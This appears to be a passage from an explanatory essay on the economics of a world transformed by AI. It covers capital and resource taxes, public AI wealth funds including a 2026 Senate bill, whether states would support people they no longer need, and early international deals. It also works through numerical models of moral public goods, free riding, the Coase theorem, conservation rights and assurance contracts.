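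This kind of pressure works partly because tax havens have few people and therefore small economies. In an automated world, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it and even threaten them militarily. Trammell hopes AI will make it easier to monitor agreements and commit to enforcing them. Mowshowitz thinks governments could already do a lot by restricting capital movements and pressuring weaker countries. On this view, the main question is whether the people in power would want to.

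Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it there is. But a land tax is limited by what the land earns, because nobody would be willing to own a field that earned $1,000 a year and was taxed $1,100. Since natural resources receive only about 5% of income, a tax on them couldn't redistribute much more than that, and an owner of robots would keep almost everything.

Even so, 5% could be enough to prevent poverty. In a country with an average income of $80,000, it would pay everyone $4,000 a year. If automation made the country a hundred times richer and the share stayed at 5%, it would pay everyone $400,000 a year. A resource tax could therefore make everyone comfortable while barely changing who owns the capital.

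### Giving people cash, a public fund or shares

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control over capital they give citizens. A universal basic income gives everyone cash and gives them the least control. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf. Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own.

| Proposal | What citizens get | Who votes the shares | What happens if a company moves abroad |
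|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | Private shareholders | The government may lose the tax revenue |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or public services | The government | The fund still receives dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | Citizens still receive dividends |

Public shareholding avoids part of the problem with capital taxes, because a government that owns shares still receives dividends if the company moves abroad. A democratically run fund with a large stake could also give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders who never vote together.

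People who received cash could buy shares themselves, so the government would need a reason to buy shares for them. They might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including those who would rather spend the money, from a few very rich people. A large public fund might have access to private investments that small savers can't make. If people owned the shares individually, the government would still have to decide whether to let them sell.

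In June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund as a one-off tax, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). According to a Congressional Research Service report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and the government would get voting rights and board seats. The public would receive direct payments as the shares rose in value. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs.

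Supporters expect the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to MoveOn's *Tell Congress*, a petition for the bill. That is about $20,000 per American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get around $800, far too little to replace a wage. But if the companies became fifty times as valuable, the same 4% would give each person about $41,000 a year.

Taking existing shares once doesn't directly reduce the reward for future investment, so it might slow growth less than an annual tax would, but only if investors believed the government wouldn't do it again. A one-time transfer also misses companies that don't exist yet. If new firms made up half of the AI industry's value, the public's 50% stake in the old ones would be only 25% of the industry. The public might also never get the shares, because the companies or their shareholders could challenge the law as unconstitutional.

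President Trump has also discussed government stakes with AI companies, though IANS reports that the details weren't public as of July. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government with a large stake in an AI company would lose money whenever its rules reduced the company's profits, so it might regulate less strictly.

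Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are a poor fit for this model because they differ so much from the industries that finance existing funds, such as oil in Norway and Alaska. An oil field can't move when the government takes a share, but AI researchers and their investors could start a new company in another country.

### Whether states would still act for people they don't need

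All of these policies require a government that wants to help people who own little. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, Rudolf Laine doubts that governments would keep wanting to. Laine thinks states came to treat ordinary people better over the past few centuries partly because moral ideas changed and partly because countries could afford it. But states also had a selfish reason, since free, educated and prosperous people made them stronger. AI would make generosity cheaper but remove much of the selfish reason for it.

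Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a girl's education and later collects an extra $400,000 in taxes on her wages. It would gain financially even if it cared nothing about her. If machines did all the work, she would have no wages to tax, so the government would need some other reason to educate her.

Laine also relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have always come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Meade's figures for Britain are consistent with this. The share of personal wealth owned by the wealthiest 5% fell across both world wars but remained large. It was 87% just before the First World War, 79% in the late 1930s and 75% in 1960. Laine expects countries competing over AI to court the owners of capital rather than tax them heavily. One possible exception is a new political movement among people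 who no longer have jobs and can spend all their time on politics.

Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power without being useful. Workers could once demand political rights because the economy needed them, but a group that can cause enough disruption can also demand a say. Societies would have to preserve this power deliberately. They compare it to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now often get from going to the gym.

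Kulveit disagrees in a comment under the essay. A biological weapon, one of the essay's examples of disruptive power, mainly threatens people, so a state has less to fear from it the more it runs on machines. If the threat did work, a self-interested state would see a large, free population as a danger and might try to shrink or confine it. Kulveit adds that governments also depend on people to do their thinking and to staff their armies and police, and that people can revolt. AI could weaken all of these checks on governments at about the same time as it made human labour worthless.

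Trammell and Ho describe a system in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a device that could shut it down. Citizens could then switch off capital, much as workers now go on strike. Trammell and Ho admit that a badly designed system would be extremely dangerous. It would also have to be in place before citizens lost their influence, since a state that could safely ignore voters could probably disable the devices too.

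Trammell and Ho's more reassuring evidence is that essentially every developed country already supports many people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, especially the elderly, the disabled and the very poor. They think this could continue if the rich enforce taxes on one another. Each taxpayer helps fund a legal system that punishes tax cheats, and pays partly to avoid being punished by the others.

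Pensions are weak evidence that governments would support people they don't need, because retired people vote, used to work, and receive money from workers who expect to grow old themselves. Benefits for people born with severe disabilities are better evidence, since many recipients have never had a job and most taxpayers don't expect to need them. But other people still do the work, run the government and serve in the army, and some of them are the recipients' relatives. No country has had to support a population in which almost nobody is useful to the state.

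If the economy became a thousand times larger, 1% of its output would be ten times its entire output today. Mowshowitz thinks payments funded by a very small tax could therefore make everyone rich by current standards, but calls them charity because the recipients would have no way to insist on them.

### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Countries that expect to lose from AI have more to offer in a deal while the outcome is uncertain, because the eventual winner might still fear losing. Once the winner is clear, they have little to offer it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing early to share future resources.

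In Forethought's example, each of two countries has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give it 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Suppose each country values resources logarithmically, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In base 10, the logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The gamble is therefore worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain, which is one fiftieth of what each country would get from an even split.

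The stronger side becomes less willing to share as it grows more confident of winning. At a 90% chance of winning, it values the gamble at about 4,000 units, so it still prefers an even split. At 95%, it values the gamble at about 6,300 and would demand more than half. Once it is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to share anything. The argument also depends on both sides disliking risk. A country with linear preferences would value a gamble with a 50% chance of winning at 5,000.5 units and slightly prefer it to the even split.

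The same reasoning might help with a global capital tax. Governments have more reason to agree on a common tax before capital starts moving, when they don't know whether they will become tax havens or lose capital to them.

Making such an agreement is easier than enforcing it. A country that later became confident it could take everything would have a strong reason to break its promise. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that powerful parties have often broken theirs. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, so that neither could gain a decisive lead by cheating once. They might also jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. But technology that would let one country suddenly pull ahead might be easy to hide, and leaders might not trust an untested enforcement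 system.

The main argument for waiting is that people may give away something valuable before they understand it. Forethought also discusses deals between individuals. For example, a cautious person might trade part of a possible claim on the stars for a more certain income. She might later discover uses for those resources she hadn't imagined, and if human labour had become worthless, she couldn't earn back what she had lost. Many Russians made a similar mistake with their vouchers. Forethought suggests limiting how much people can commit early, perhaps to 10% of their future claims, and letting courts cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

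Countries could reduce the same risk by making their agreement temporary. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one country had pulled ahead by the time of the review, it could demand a larger share. If both countries expected that, they might spend the years before the review racing for the lead, and the agreement could break down.

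## Why private owners underfund what everyone values

Suppose the owner of the rainforest in the earlier example would sell it for $5 billion, and saving the whole forest is worth $10 to each of the two billion people who want to save it. If everyone paid $2.50, they could buy it, and each would get something worth four times what they paid. But one person's $2.50 pays for only half a billionth of the forest, which is worth about half a millionth of a cent to that person. Whatever the others do, each person is better off keeping the money, so nobody pays and the owner cuts down the trees.

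The standing forest is a public good, which means everyone can enjoy it at once and nobody can be shut out. *The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes when people have a reason to let others pay for such a good. They do when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, contributing costs a person more than they get back from it, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. If some people pay anyway, the rest free ride on them, and the group gets less of the good than everyone would like. Nobody pays for the forest, so nobody is free riding, but the incentive not to pay is the same.

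Large groups have more trouble than small ones getting people to contribute to a shared benefit. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can hardly do the same, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Cullity adds that in a small group, contributing may even be in a person's own interest. Someone in a town without police might join a patrol, but would gladly avoid paying for a police force that millions of others support.

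Many people who will never see the rainforest want it to exist, which makes it a moral public good. Owners of ordinary public goods can sometimes charge for them. Harbours, for example, may once have paid for lighthouses with fees from ships that docked. But nobody can charge people for knowing that poverty has ended in a distant country, because they have what they wanted as soon as it ends, whether or not they paid. Only contributors can feel the pride of having helped, so that pride is a private good, and it may explain some of today's donations.

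Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), expect moral public goods to matter more in the far future. An owner will never visit most of her galaxies, so they can benefit her mainly by satisfying her moral or ideological aims.

### From poor relief to moral public goods

The free-market economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, applied this reasoning to poverty. Seeing poverty distressed him, so he benefited when it was relieved, whoever paid. He thought people might contribute willingly if they were sure everyone else would, but not otherwise. Neighbours in a small community can press each other to give, but this is much harder in a large, impersonal one. Friedman considered private charity the most desirable remedy in many ways, but he accepted this argument for having the government set a minimum standard of living.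 He saw no way to decide how high that minimum should be except by how much tax most people would impose on themselves.

Hochman and Rodgers (1969) formalized the argument in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. Economists had usually treated redistribution as a question of fairness, separate from efficiency, which implied that the people who paid for it got nothing in return. In the model, Mutt earns $10,000 and Jeff earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, he may gain by giving Jeff money until he values the next dollar as much for himself as for Jeff. With only two people, Mutt would probably give the money voluntarily. With thousands of Mutts, each would wait for the others to give, so all of them might vote for a tax that made them pay.

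In one example, five people earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and each wants to give every poorer person 5% of the gap between their incomes. After all the transfers, the richest has paid $500 and the poorest has received $500, and the rich have paid a larger fraction of their income than people in the middle. Everyone prefers this to no redistribution, so the tax can be justified without judging whose happiness matters more.

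Real taxes fit the model less well. Hochman and Rodgers cite estimates that government taxes and spending in the United States in 1960 gave a typical family with an income of $800 a year a net gain of $441, but a family with $2,500 a net gain of $1,110. If taxes only reflected what generous taxpayers wanted, the poorest families should have gained most. Hochman and Rodgers suggest, as one explanation, that these families had almost no political power. Kuehn (2022), in *The Hardest of All the Problems*, recounts that the economist James Buchanan at first made an even broader case for redistribution than theirs but had largely rejected it by the mid-1970s.

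Hochman and Rodgers worked out what each giver would want to transfer to each poorer person, one pair at a time. On that approach, someone who always values her own dollar above a stranger's gives nothing. Christiano (2020) shows in *Moral public goods* that she might still want a tax. In his example, a kingdom has a thousand nobles, who receive 90% of all income, and a million peasants. An extra dollar is worth about 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But each noble cares about herself as much as about all the peasants put together, and so a million times more than about any one of them. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to her as keeping it. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, which is worth ten times as much to her as the dollar she gave up.

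The gain shrinks as the peasants get richer. If everyone's welfare is logarithmic in income, each noble would most prefer a tax of about 44%, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes. Each would still prefer any rate up to about 89% to no tax. Christiano thinks the argument supports taking something like half of high incomes, but not making everyone equal. Waldmann (2007) argues in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution* that redistribution can benefit everyone even if people give a stranger's well-being only 0.00001 times the weight of their own.

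Governments can also free ride on one another. Suppose people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Christiano suggests that each country acting alone might then send 10% of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer an agreement for all rich countries to send 50%.

A commenter under Christiano's post doubts that people want such things as much as this implies. If people wanted global poverty to end, the commenter argues, governments would presumably work together on foreign aid as hard as they do on pollution and weapons. The commenter later conceded having overlooked the World Bank and an international aid target. The commenter also suspects that people donate mainly to see themselves as good. If so, an agreement to fund the shared good would offer donors little, because they already get what they want from their own small gifts.

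### A million owners and one shared good

In Forethought's simplest example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with something only she values, such as simulations of herself, or with something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. The private use is worth 1,000 to the owner, and the shared use is worth 1 to each of the million people.

An owner acting alone gets 1,000 from the private use of her galaxy and 1 from the shared use, so she chooses the private use. The others do the same, and each gets 1,000. If they all agree to choose the shared use, each gets 1,000,000 from the million galaxies, a thousand times as much. But an owner who breaks the agreement while the others keep it gets 999,999 from their galaxies and 1,000 from her own, which is 999 more than she would get by keeping it. If every owner reasons this way, each gets only 1,000.

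Shared goods can bring owners far larger gains than hybrid goods can, because a shared good only has to be worth a little to each of many owners. A hybrid good such as the society that is both blissful and wise can at most double what each of two owners gets. A hundredfold gain from a hybrid good would require a hundred owners and a single kind of society that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards, which probably doesn't exist.

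Forethought then adds ordinary needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what she spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what she spends on private projects, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Basics matter a great deal at first, but each further dollar of them matters less. Private projects and the shared good are linear, so the last dollar is worth as much as the first.

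The next dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*) to her utility. This falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of private projects, once she has spent $400 on basics. She spends the rest on private projects, because a dollar of the shared good is worth only 5 × 10⁻¹² to her. A single owner of the whole $100 trillion would do the same. If the ten billion people each own $10,000 and act alone, each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects.

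Now suppose they act together, so that whenever one person gives a dollar, everyone else does too. Her dollar then brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to her. That is twice the value of a dollar spent on private projects, so she stops funding them. Once she has spent $100 on basics, giving a dollar is also worth more to her than spending another on them, so she gives the remaining $9,900 to the shared good.

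| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person's utility rises from 260 when people act alone to 505 when they all act together. This is less than a twofold increase, compared with a thousandfold increase in the galaxies example, because ten billion people is only twice the number needed to make an agreement worthwhile.

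### How many owners it takes

A dollar spent on private projects is worth 0.025 to its owner. If each of *N* participants gives a dollar to the shared good, each of them gains *N* × 5 × 10⁻¹². The two are equal when *N* is five billion. With four billion participants, each would gain only 0.02, so even people who trusted one another completely would keep their money. In the galaxies example, the threshold is a thousand participants.

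In both cases, the threshold is the value people place on a dollar of private spending divided by the value they place on a dollar of the shared good. Nobody knows what that ratio would be for real people. Forethought considers a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible.

Only people with something to contribute count towards the threshold. If the richest 1% of the ten billion owned everything, only 100 million people could contribute, and on these numbers they would never fund the shared good, however well they cooperated. But if people valued private spending only a million times as much as the shared good, 100 million owners would be more than enough.

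Unequal shares can prevent an agreement to fund what everyone values, even when everyone owns something. Suppose one person owns half of all galaxies, and an agreement would require everyone to give the same fraction of their galaxies to shared use. Each galaxy she gives up brings only one more from the others. If she values a galaxy in private use a thousand times as much as one in shared use, she will refuse. Someone with these preferences gains from such an agreement only if she owns less than a thousandth of all galaxies. A larger owner might join if she could give a smaller fraction than the others, but then the others would gain less from the agreement.

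On these assumptions, wide ownership helps only if owners can coordinate. Without coordination, owners spend nothing on the shared good, whether there is one of them or ten billion. Forethought therefore wants power to be spread among many people, with a government that can tax them to fund what they jointly want. It is less hopeful about voluntary contracts.

Above the threshold, how generous people are also matters little in the model. If everyone in the full example cared ten times as much about the shared good, coordinated spending on it would rise only from $99 trillion to $99.99 trillion. If they cared 60% less, it would fall to zero. Both the small rise and the sudden drop come from assuming that private projects never become less valuable as people do more of them.

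### When each extra dollar matters less

Economists have long studied voluntary giving in models where each extra dollar of spending adds less value than the last. Suppose two neighbours have $120 between them, and each one's utility is the square root of their own private spending plus the square root of their combined gifts to a park. If each has $60, each gives $20 and the park gets $40. If one has $70 and the other $50, they give $30 and $10, and the park still gets $40. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review a general version of this result, in which moving money between givers doesn't change the total they give as long as all of them keep giving.

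Greater inequality changes the result. If one neighbour has $90 and the other $30, the richer one gives $45 and the poorer one gives nothing. If one has the whole $120, the park gets $60. In large groups, only the richest people give anything. Faias and colleagues report that everyone can then gain if non-givers transfer some of their money to a giver. If a thousand people each pay $1 to the only giver, and she spends half of it on the park, they all benefit from an extra $500 of park spending. But people who could organise such a payment could probably also raise money for the park directly.

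With 99 equal owners and the same square-root preferences, the differences become extreme:

- If the owners act alone, they spend 1% of their total wealth on the shared good.
- If one person owns everything, she spends 50% on it.
- If the 99 owners act together, they spend 99% on it.

A single owner runs out of good private uses for money sooner than 99 people do, so she is more willing to pay for shared goods. Under these preferences, spreading ownership without coordination makes the funding of shared goods much worse, whereas it made no difference in the linear example.

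Wide ownership can reduce funding even when people coordinate perfectly. Suppose there are 100 planets, and each owner wants one as a home and has no private use for a second. A planet devoted to the shared good is worth 1% as much to each person as a home. A single owner would keep one planet and devote 99 to the shared good. If there were instead fifty owners with two planets each, giving up all their homes would add 50 planets to the shared good, but each owner would gain only 50 × 1%, or half of what a home is worth. So they would keep 50 planets as homes and devote the other 50 to the shared good.

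People might also spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. If everyone gives 3%, the shared good gets 3% of all wealth whether one person owns everything or ten billion people do, and coordination changes nothing. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave today, since donors rarely give much more when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they thought. Such a person might be striking a bargain between her selfish and moral sides, with each getting a share of her budget. But in this model she cares only about how much she herself gives. If she cared about the total, she would have a reason to give less when others gave more, and free riding would return.

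Forethought still thinks linear preferences are plausible for very rich people. Even someone who values each extra unit of good less than the last may value her own contribution roughly linearly, because it is tiny compared with all the good in the universe. If there are already a trillion happy lives, the millionth life she adds is worth almost exactly as much to her as the first. The behaviour of today's donors is evidence against linear preferences, but none of them has had to allocate resources on the scale of a galaxy.

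### Cooperating with people out of reach

Free riding might disappear without any agreement if an owner treats her choice as evidence about what similar people elsewhere will do. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, assumes that the universe holds vast numbers of civilisations that can never affect one another, that some of their members make decisions in a similar way to hers, and that they share some of her goals but not all of them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adds that she needs a theory of rational choice, such as evidential decision theory, that tells her to act on such evidence. If she spends a dollar on the shared good, she then has reason to think that the others do the same, and she values what they produce. If she spends it on herself, they probably spend theirs on themselves, which is worth nothing to her unless they are her exact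 copies. A trillion strangers with as much to spend as she has, whose choices correlate with hers by only 1%, would count as ten billion participants, so even a single owner of the world might fund the shared good. Forethought's article gives differing views of how large this effect would be, which stem from differing views of how often people who decide alike also want the same private things. Anyone who cares only about what her choice causes has no reason to cooperate in this way, since her dollar changes nothing in another civilisation.

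### What owners might agree to fund

Coordination gets people more of what they all value, which isn't always good. They might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave huge regions of space empty as nature reserves. Forethought would consider the punishment harmful and the empty reserves worthless, and would rather the owners spent the resources enjoying themselves. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But a group whose members care about the same thing is also easier to threaten, because an enemy can target them all at once by promising to create something they all hate.

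Agreements to fund shared goods help only when people want some of the same things and also want different things for themselves. They don't help if people's values become completely different, because then no shared good exists, or identical, because then people will fund the same things without a deal. Even a successful agreement among humans might fill the galaxies with happy humans when other kinds of minds could have flourished more on the same resources.

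Owners may also fund a narrower good instead of the one that everyone values. Suppose there are ten billion people, and a billion of them belong to one nation. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a unit of resources at 1 if it goes to her private projects, 0.01 if it benefits her nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to something all humanity values. For each unit she gives, a deal with her billion compatriots is worth 10⁹ × 0.01, or ten million, to her, while a deal with all ten billion people is worth 10¹⁰ × 0.0001, or one million. Either deal is far better for her than acting alone, but she will choose the national one. If everyone belongs to a nation of that size and has the same preferences, ten nations will each fund their own projects, and the good that all ten billion people value will get no funding.

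## Whether contracts, property law or government can protect shared preferences

Suppose 100 million people want a wild region left alone, and its owner wants to mine it. The region could be a mountain range on Earth or a moon of Saturn, and most of those people will never go there. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) points out that people's market choices generally don't reveal what they would give up to protect such a place.

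Mining the region would be worth $50 billion to the owner. Each of the 100 million people could pay at most $200 to prevent it, but would refuse any offer below $2,000 to permit it. If the owner has the right to mine, the public can offer her at most $20 billion, so she turns it down and mines. If the public has the right to keep the region wild, she would have to pay at least $200 billion, so she doesn't mine. Even if bargaining took no time or money and nobody tried to free ride, whether the region is mined would depend on who was given the right first.

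### Where the Coase theorem fails

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining costs nothing, the law often determines who pays but not how people use a resource. Suppose a rancher's extra steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the steer earns the rancher $5, he keeps it whether or not he is legally liable for the damage. If liable, he pays the $3, and if not, he refuses the farmer's offer of up to $3 to get rid of it. If the steer earns only $2, he gets rid of it in both cases, because if liable he would rather lose $2 than pay $3, and if not, the farmer would gladly pay him $2.50 to remove it.

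Economists later turned this into the Coase theorem, which has dozens of versions. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims within it. The first is that rational people who can bargain at no cost will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights. The second is that changing who holds the rights won't change how they use the resources. This requires extra conditions, including that people's wealth doesn't limit how strongly they can express what they want.

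The wild region fits the first claim but not the second. Both outcomes are efficient, because the public can't afford to stop the owner if she holds the right, and she can't afford to buy the public's permission if the public holds it. People's budgets limit what they can pay for the region but not what they can demand for giving it up.

Many experiments have found this gap. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) covers 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. On average, people asked about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, and experiments with real money found much the same gap as hypothetical ones. Horowitz and McConnell suggest that the public would preserve roughly seven times as much land if it held the development rights as if it had to buy them.

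The gap was largest for goods least like ordinary purchases, and Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirmed that it is larger for public goods than for private ones. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept* uses a study of wetlands in northern Quebec to argue that some of the gap may come from how researchers ask the question. The tenfold gap in the wild-region example is larger than average, but any gap above 2.5 would produce the same result, because $500 from each of 100 million people is $50 billion. The median gap across experiments was 2.6, which would only just be enough.

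The public's wealth matters whether the owner or the public holds the right. If the 100 million people lost their wages and could pay only $20 each, the most they could offer the owner would fall to $2 billion. If they held the right instead, poverty might make them accept $400 each, or $40 billion in total, to let her mine.

### Consent or compensation

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, nobody can take the right unless its holder agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without asking but must pay compensation, usually in an amount a court sets. For example, a driver who dents your car owes you the cost of the repair, not whatever you would have charged for permission.

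| Who holds the right | What the other side needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Her consent | The public can't pay enough, and she mines |
| Owner | Compensation of $50 billion | The public still can't pay enough, and she mines |
| Public | Everyone's consent | She can't pay $200 billion, and the region stays wild |
| Public | Compensation of $200 each | She pays $20 billion and mines |
| Public | Compensation of $2,000 each | She can't pay $200 billion, and the region stays wild |

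Giving the public the right therefore isn't enough if a court values the region at what people could have paid for it. But requiring consent would give each of the 100 million people a veto, so one person who refused every price could prevent mining even if it were worth $1 trillion. Such people aren't rare, at least in surveys. Horowitz and McConnell left out one study because 81% of its answers were refusals to accept any compensation.

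Calabresi and Melamed also described rights, like the Alaskan shares, that the holder may not sell at any price. If the public's right were like this, the region would stay wild no matter how valuable mining became.

### Buying the land, or some of the rights to it

The simplest private way to protect land is to buy it. In 2000 the Nature Conservancy, an American charity, bought most of Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific for $30 million. A trust can do this when a few donors care enough to pay without waiting for everyone else, but this gets much harder as the price rises. In 2007 Ecuador offered not to extract the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the Amazon if the rest of the world paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected the oil to earn. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target, and the president cancelled the offer.

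A trust can save money by buying only some of the rights to a piece of land. Under a conservation easement, the owner keeps the land but sells or gives away the right to develop it, and the restriction binds every later owner. If a ranch is worth $10 million to a builder and $7 million as a ranch, a trust can protect it for about $3 million while the owner keeps ranching. An easement would save very little on the wild region. That land earns nothing if people leave it alone, so its owner would want almost the full $50 billion for the development rights. The trust must also inspect the land indefinitely and sue anyone who breaks the terms.

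A covenant is an older kind of promise about land that can bind later buyers. In 1808 Charles Tulk sold the garden in London's Leicester Square to a buyer who promised to keep it open. Forty years later, a new owner who knew about the promise wanted to build there, and a court stopped him. But Tulk still owned houses on the square, and English courts later decided that only people with land nearby could enforce such promises. That rule would exclude nearly all of the 100 million people who care about the wild region. American legislatures passed conservation easement laws partly to remove such obstacles.

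Covenants can also protect preferences that most people now find repugnant. In the early twentieth century, many white American homeowners promised one another never to sell to Black families. The Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that courts could not enforce these promises.

### Paying only if others pay

Suppose a smaller region costs $9 billion and is worth $200 to each of the same 100 million people. Together they value it at $20 billion, so they can afford it, but each would still prefer the others to pay.

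Under an assurance contract, people pledge money that is collected only if enough of them sign, so nobody risks wasting money on a failed campaign. But if the contract needs 90 million people to pledge $100 each, a woman deciding whether to sign does best when 90 million others sign and she doesn't, because the region is then saved at no cost to her. Her signature makes a difference only if exactly 89,999,999 others sign. Even if people sign independently and everyone expects the total to be close to the target, the chance of this is only about 1 in 7,500. Her signature's contribution to saving the region is therefore worth about three cents to her on average, while signing costs her $100 whenever the contract succeeds.

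A contract that needs all 100 million signatures removes the temptation to stay out, because it fails if anyone does. But it also fails if anyone forgets, misunderstands or refuses out of spite. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of not signing, about 100 people won't sign, and the chance of getting every signature is practically zero.

Forethought modelled contracts that need 90% of people to sign. When 1,000 people could each get $9 of value for $1, the contract succeeded about a third of the time. With 100 million people, it succeeded 99% of the time if each could get $90,000 of value for $1, but almost never if each could get $900. Solving Forethought's equation gives about one success in 1,000 for the $900 case, although Forethought reported one in 100,000. The model treats people as caring only about the result. Many real donors give because they think they should, so real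 contracts may succeed more often.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, which pays signers a bonus if too few people sign. If the bonus is $5 and the contract requires everyone to sign, signing is the best choice whatever the others do. The woman gains $100 if they all sign, because she pays $100 for something worth $200 to her, and she gets $5 if they don't. If the contract requires only 90% to sign, however, she can still hope that others will save the region without her. The bonus doesn't remove that temptation, because she would collect it only if the campaign failed. The organiser also takes a large risk, since he would owe $400 million if 80 million people signed and the campaign still failed.

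Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk, recommends these contracts when people already know which good they want and only need to contribute. A forum post, *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, praises the idea but says nobody is using it.

Another method, quadratic funding, helps reveal what people want by matching many small gifts more generously than a few large ones. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, so a hundred gifts of $1 produce $10,000, while a single gift of $100 produces $100. Someone must supply the other $9,900 in the first case, and Forethought doesn't see where the money would come from without a government that can tax people.

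### When only you know what you would pay

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a more general result about voluntary agreements. They considered a proposal that needs everyone's agreement, when each person alone knows how much they value it and other people's values give no clue to theirs. Under very mild conditions, the chance that a group will agree to a worthwhile proposal falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that agreeing would be efficient.

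To see why, suppose saving the $9 billion region costs $90 a person. Half of the people value it at $200 and the other half at $40, so it is worth $120 on average. Those who value it at $40 won't agree to pay more than that. The others can pretend that they also value it at $40, and in a group of 100 million, one person's pretence makes almost no difference to whether the deal goes through. The organiser therefore can't collect much more than $40 from anyone, which is less than half of the $90 needed. In a group of two, pretending could easily stop the deal, so someone who values the region at $200 has a reason to offer more.

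The result doesn't cover every case. If people's values are related, an organiser can learn something about each person from what the others report. An organiser can also raise much more for a park by keeping out visitors who don't pay, though nobody can exclude people from the benefit of knowing that the wild region still exists.

### How much cheaper bargaining would help

Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining much easier by verifying quality, detecting fraud, monitoring whether people keep their promises and making commitments more credible. They consider pollution a failure of bargaining, which people could solve by making a deal with the polluter if bargaining were easy enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates finding deals for the people they represent, and contracts that nobody can break.

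Whether this would save the $9 billion region depends on what counts as a cost of bargaining, and Medema shows that economists have never agreed on this. If the term covers only meetings, haggling and paperwork, removing those costs doesn't guarantee a deal, because people can still hide what they want. If it also covers finding out what everyone knows and wants, removing the costs eliminates free riding, but critics then call the Coase theorem a tautology because it assumes away whatever could prevent a deal. AI delegates would probably eliminate most of the paperwork, but they might not reveal what people want, since a delegate that faithfully serves someone who wants to free ride will keep her secret.

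If AI could read everyone's preferences, an organiser could offer a contract only to people who would gain from it, with the contract taking effect only if they all sign. If each of 100 million people had a one-in-a-billion chance of not signing, the contract would succeed about 90% of the time.

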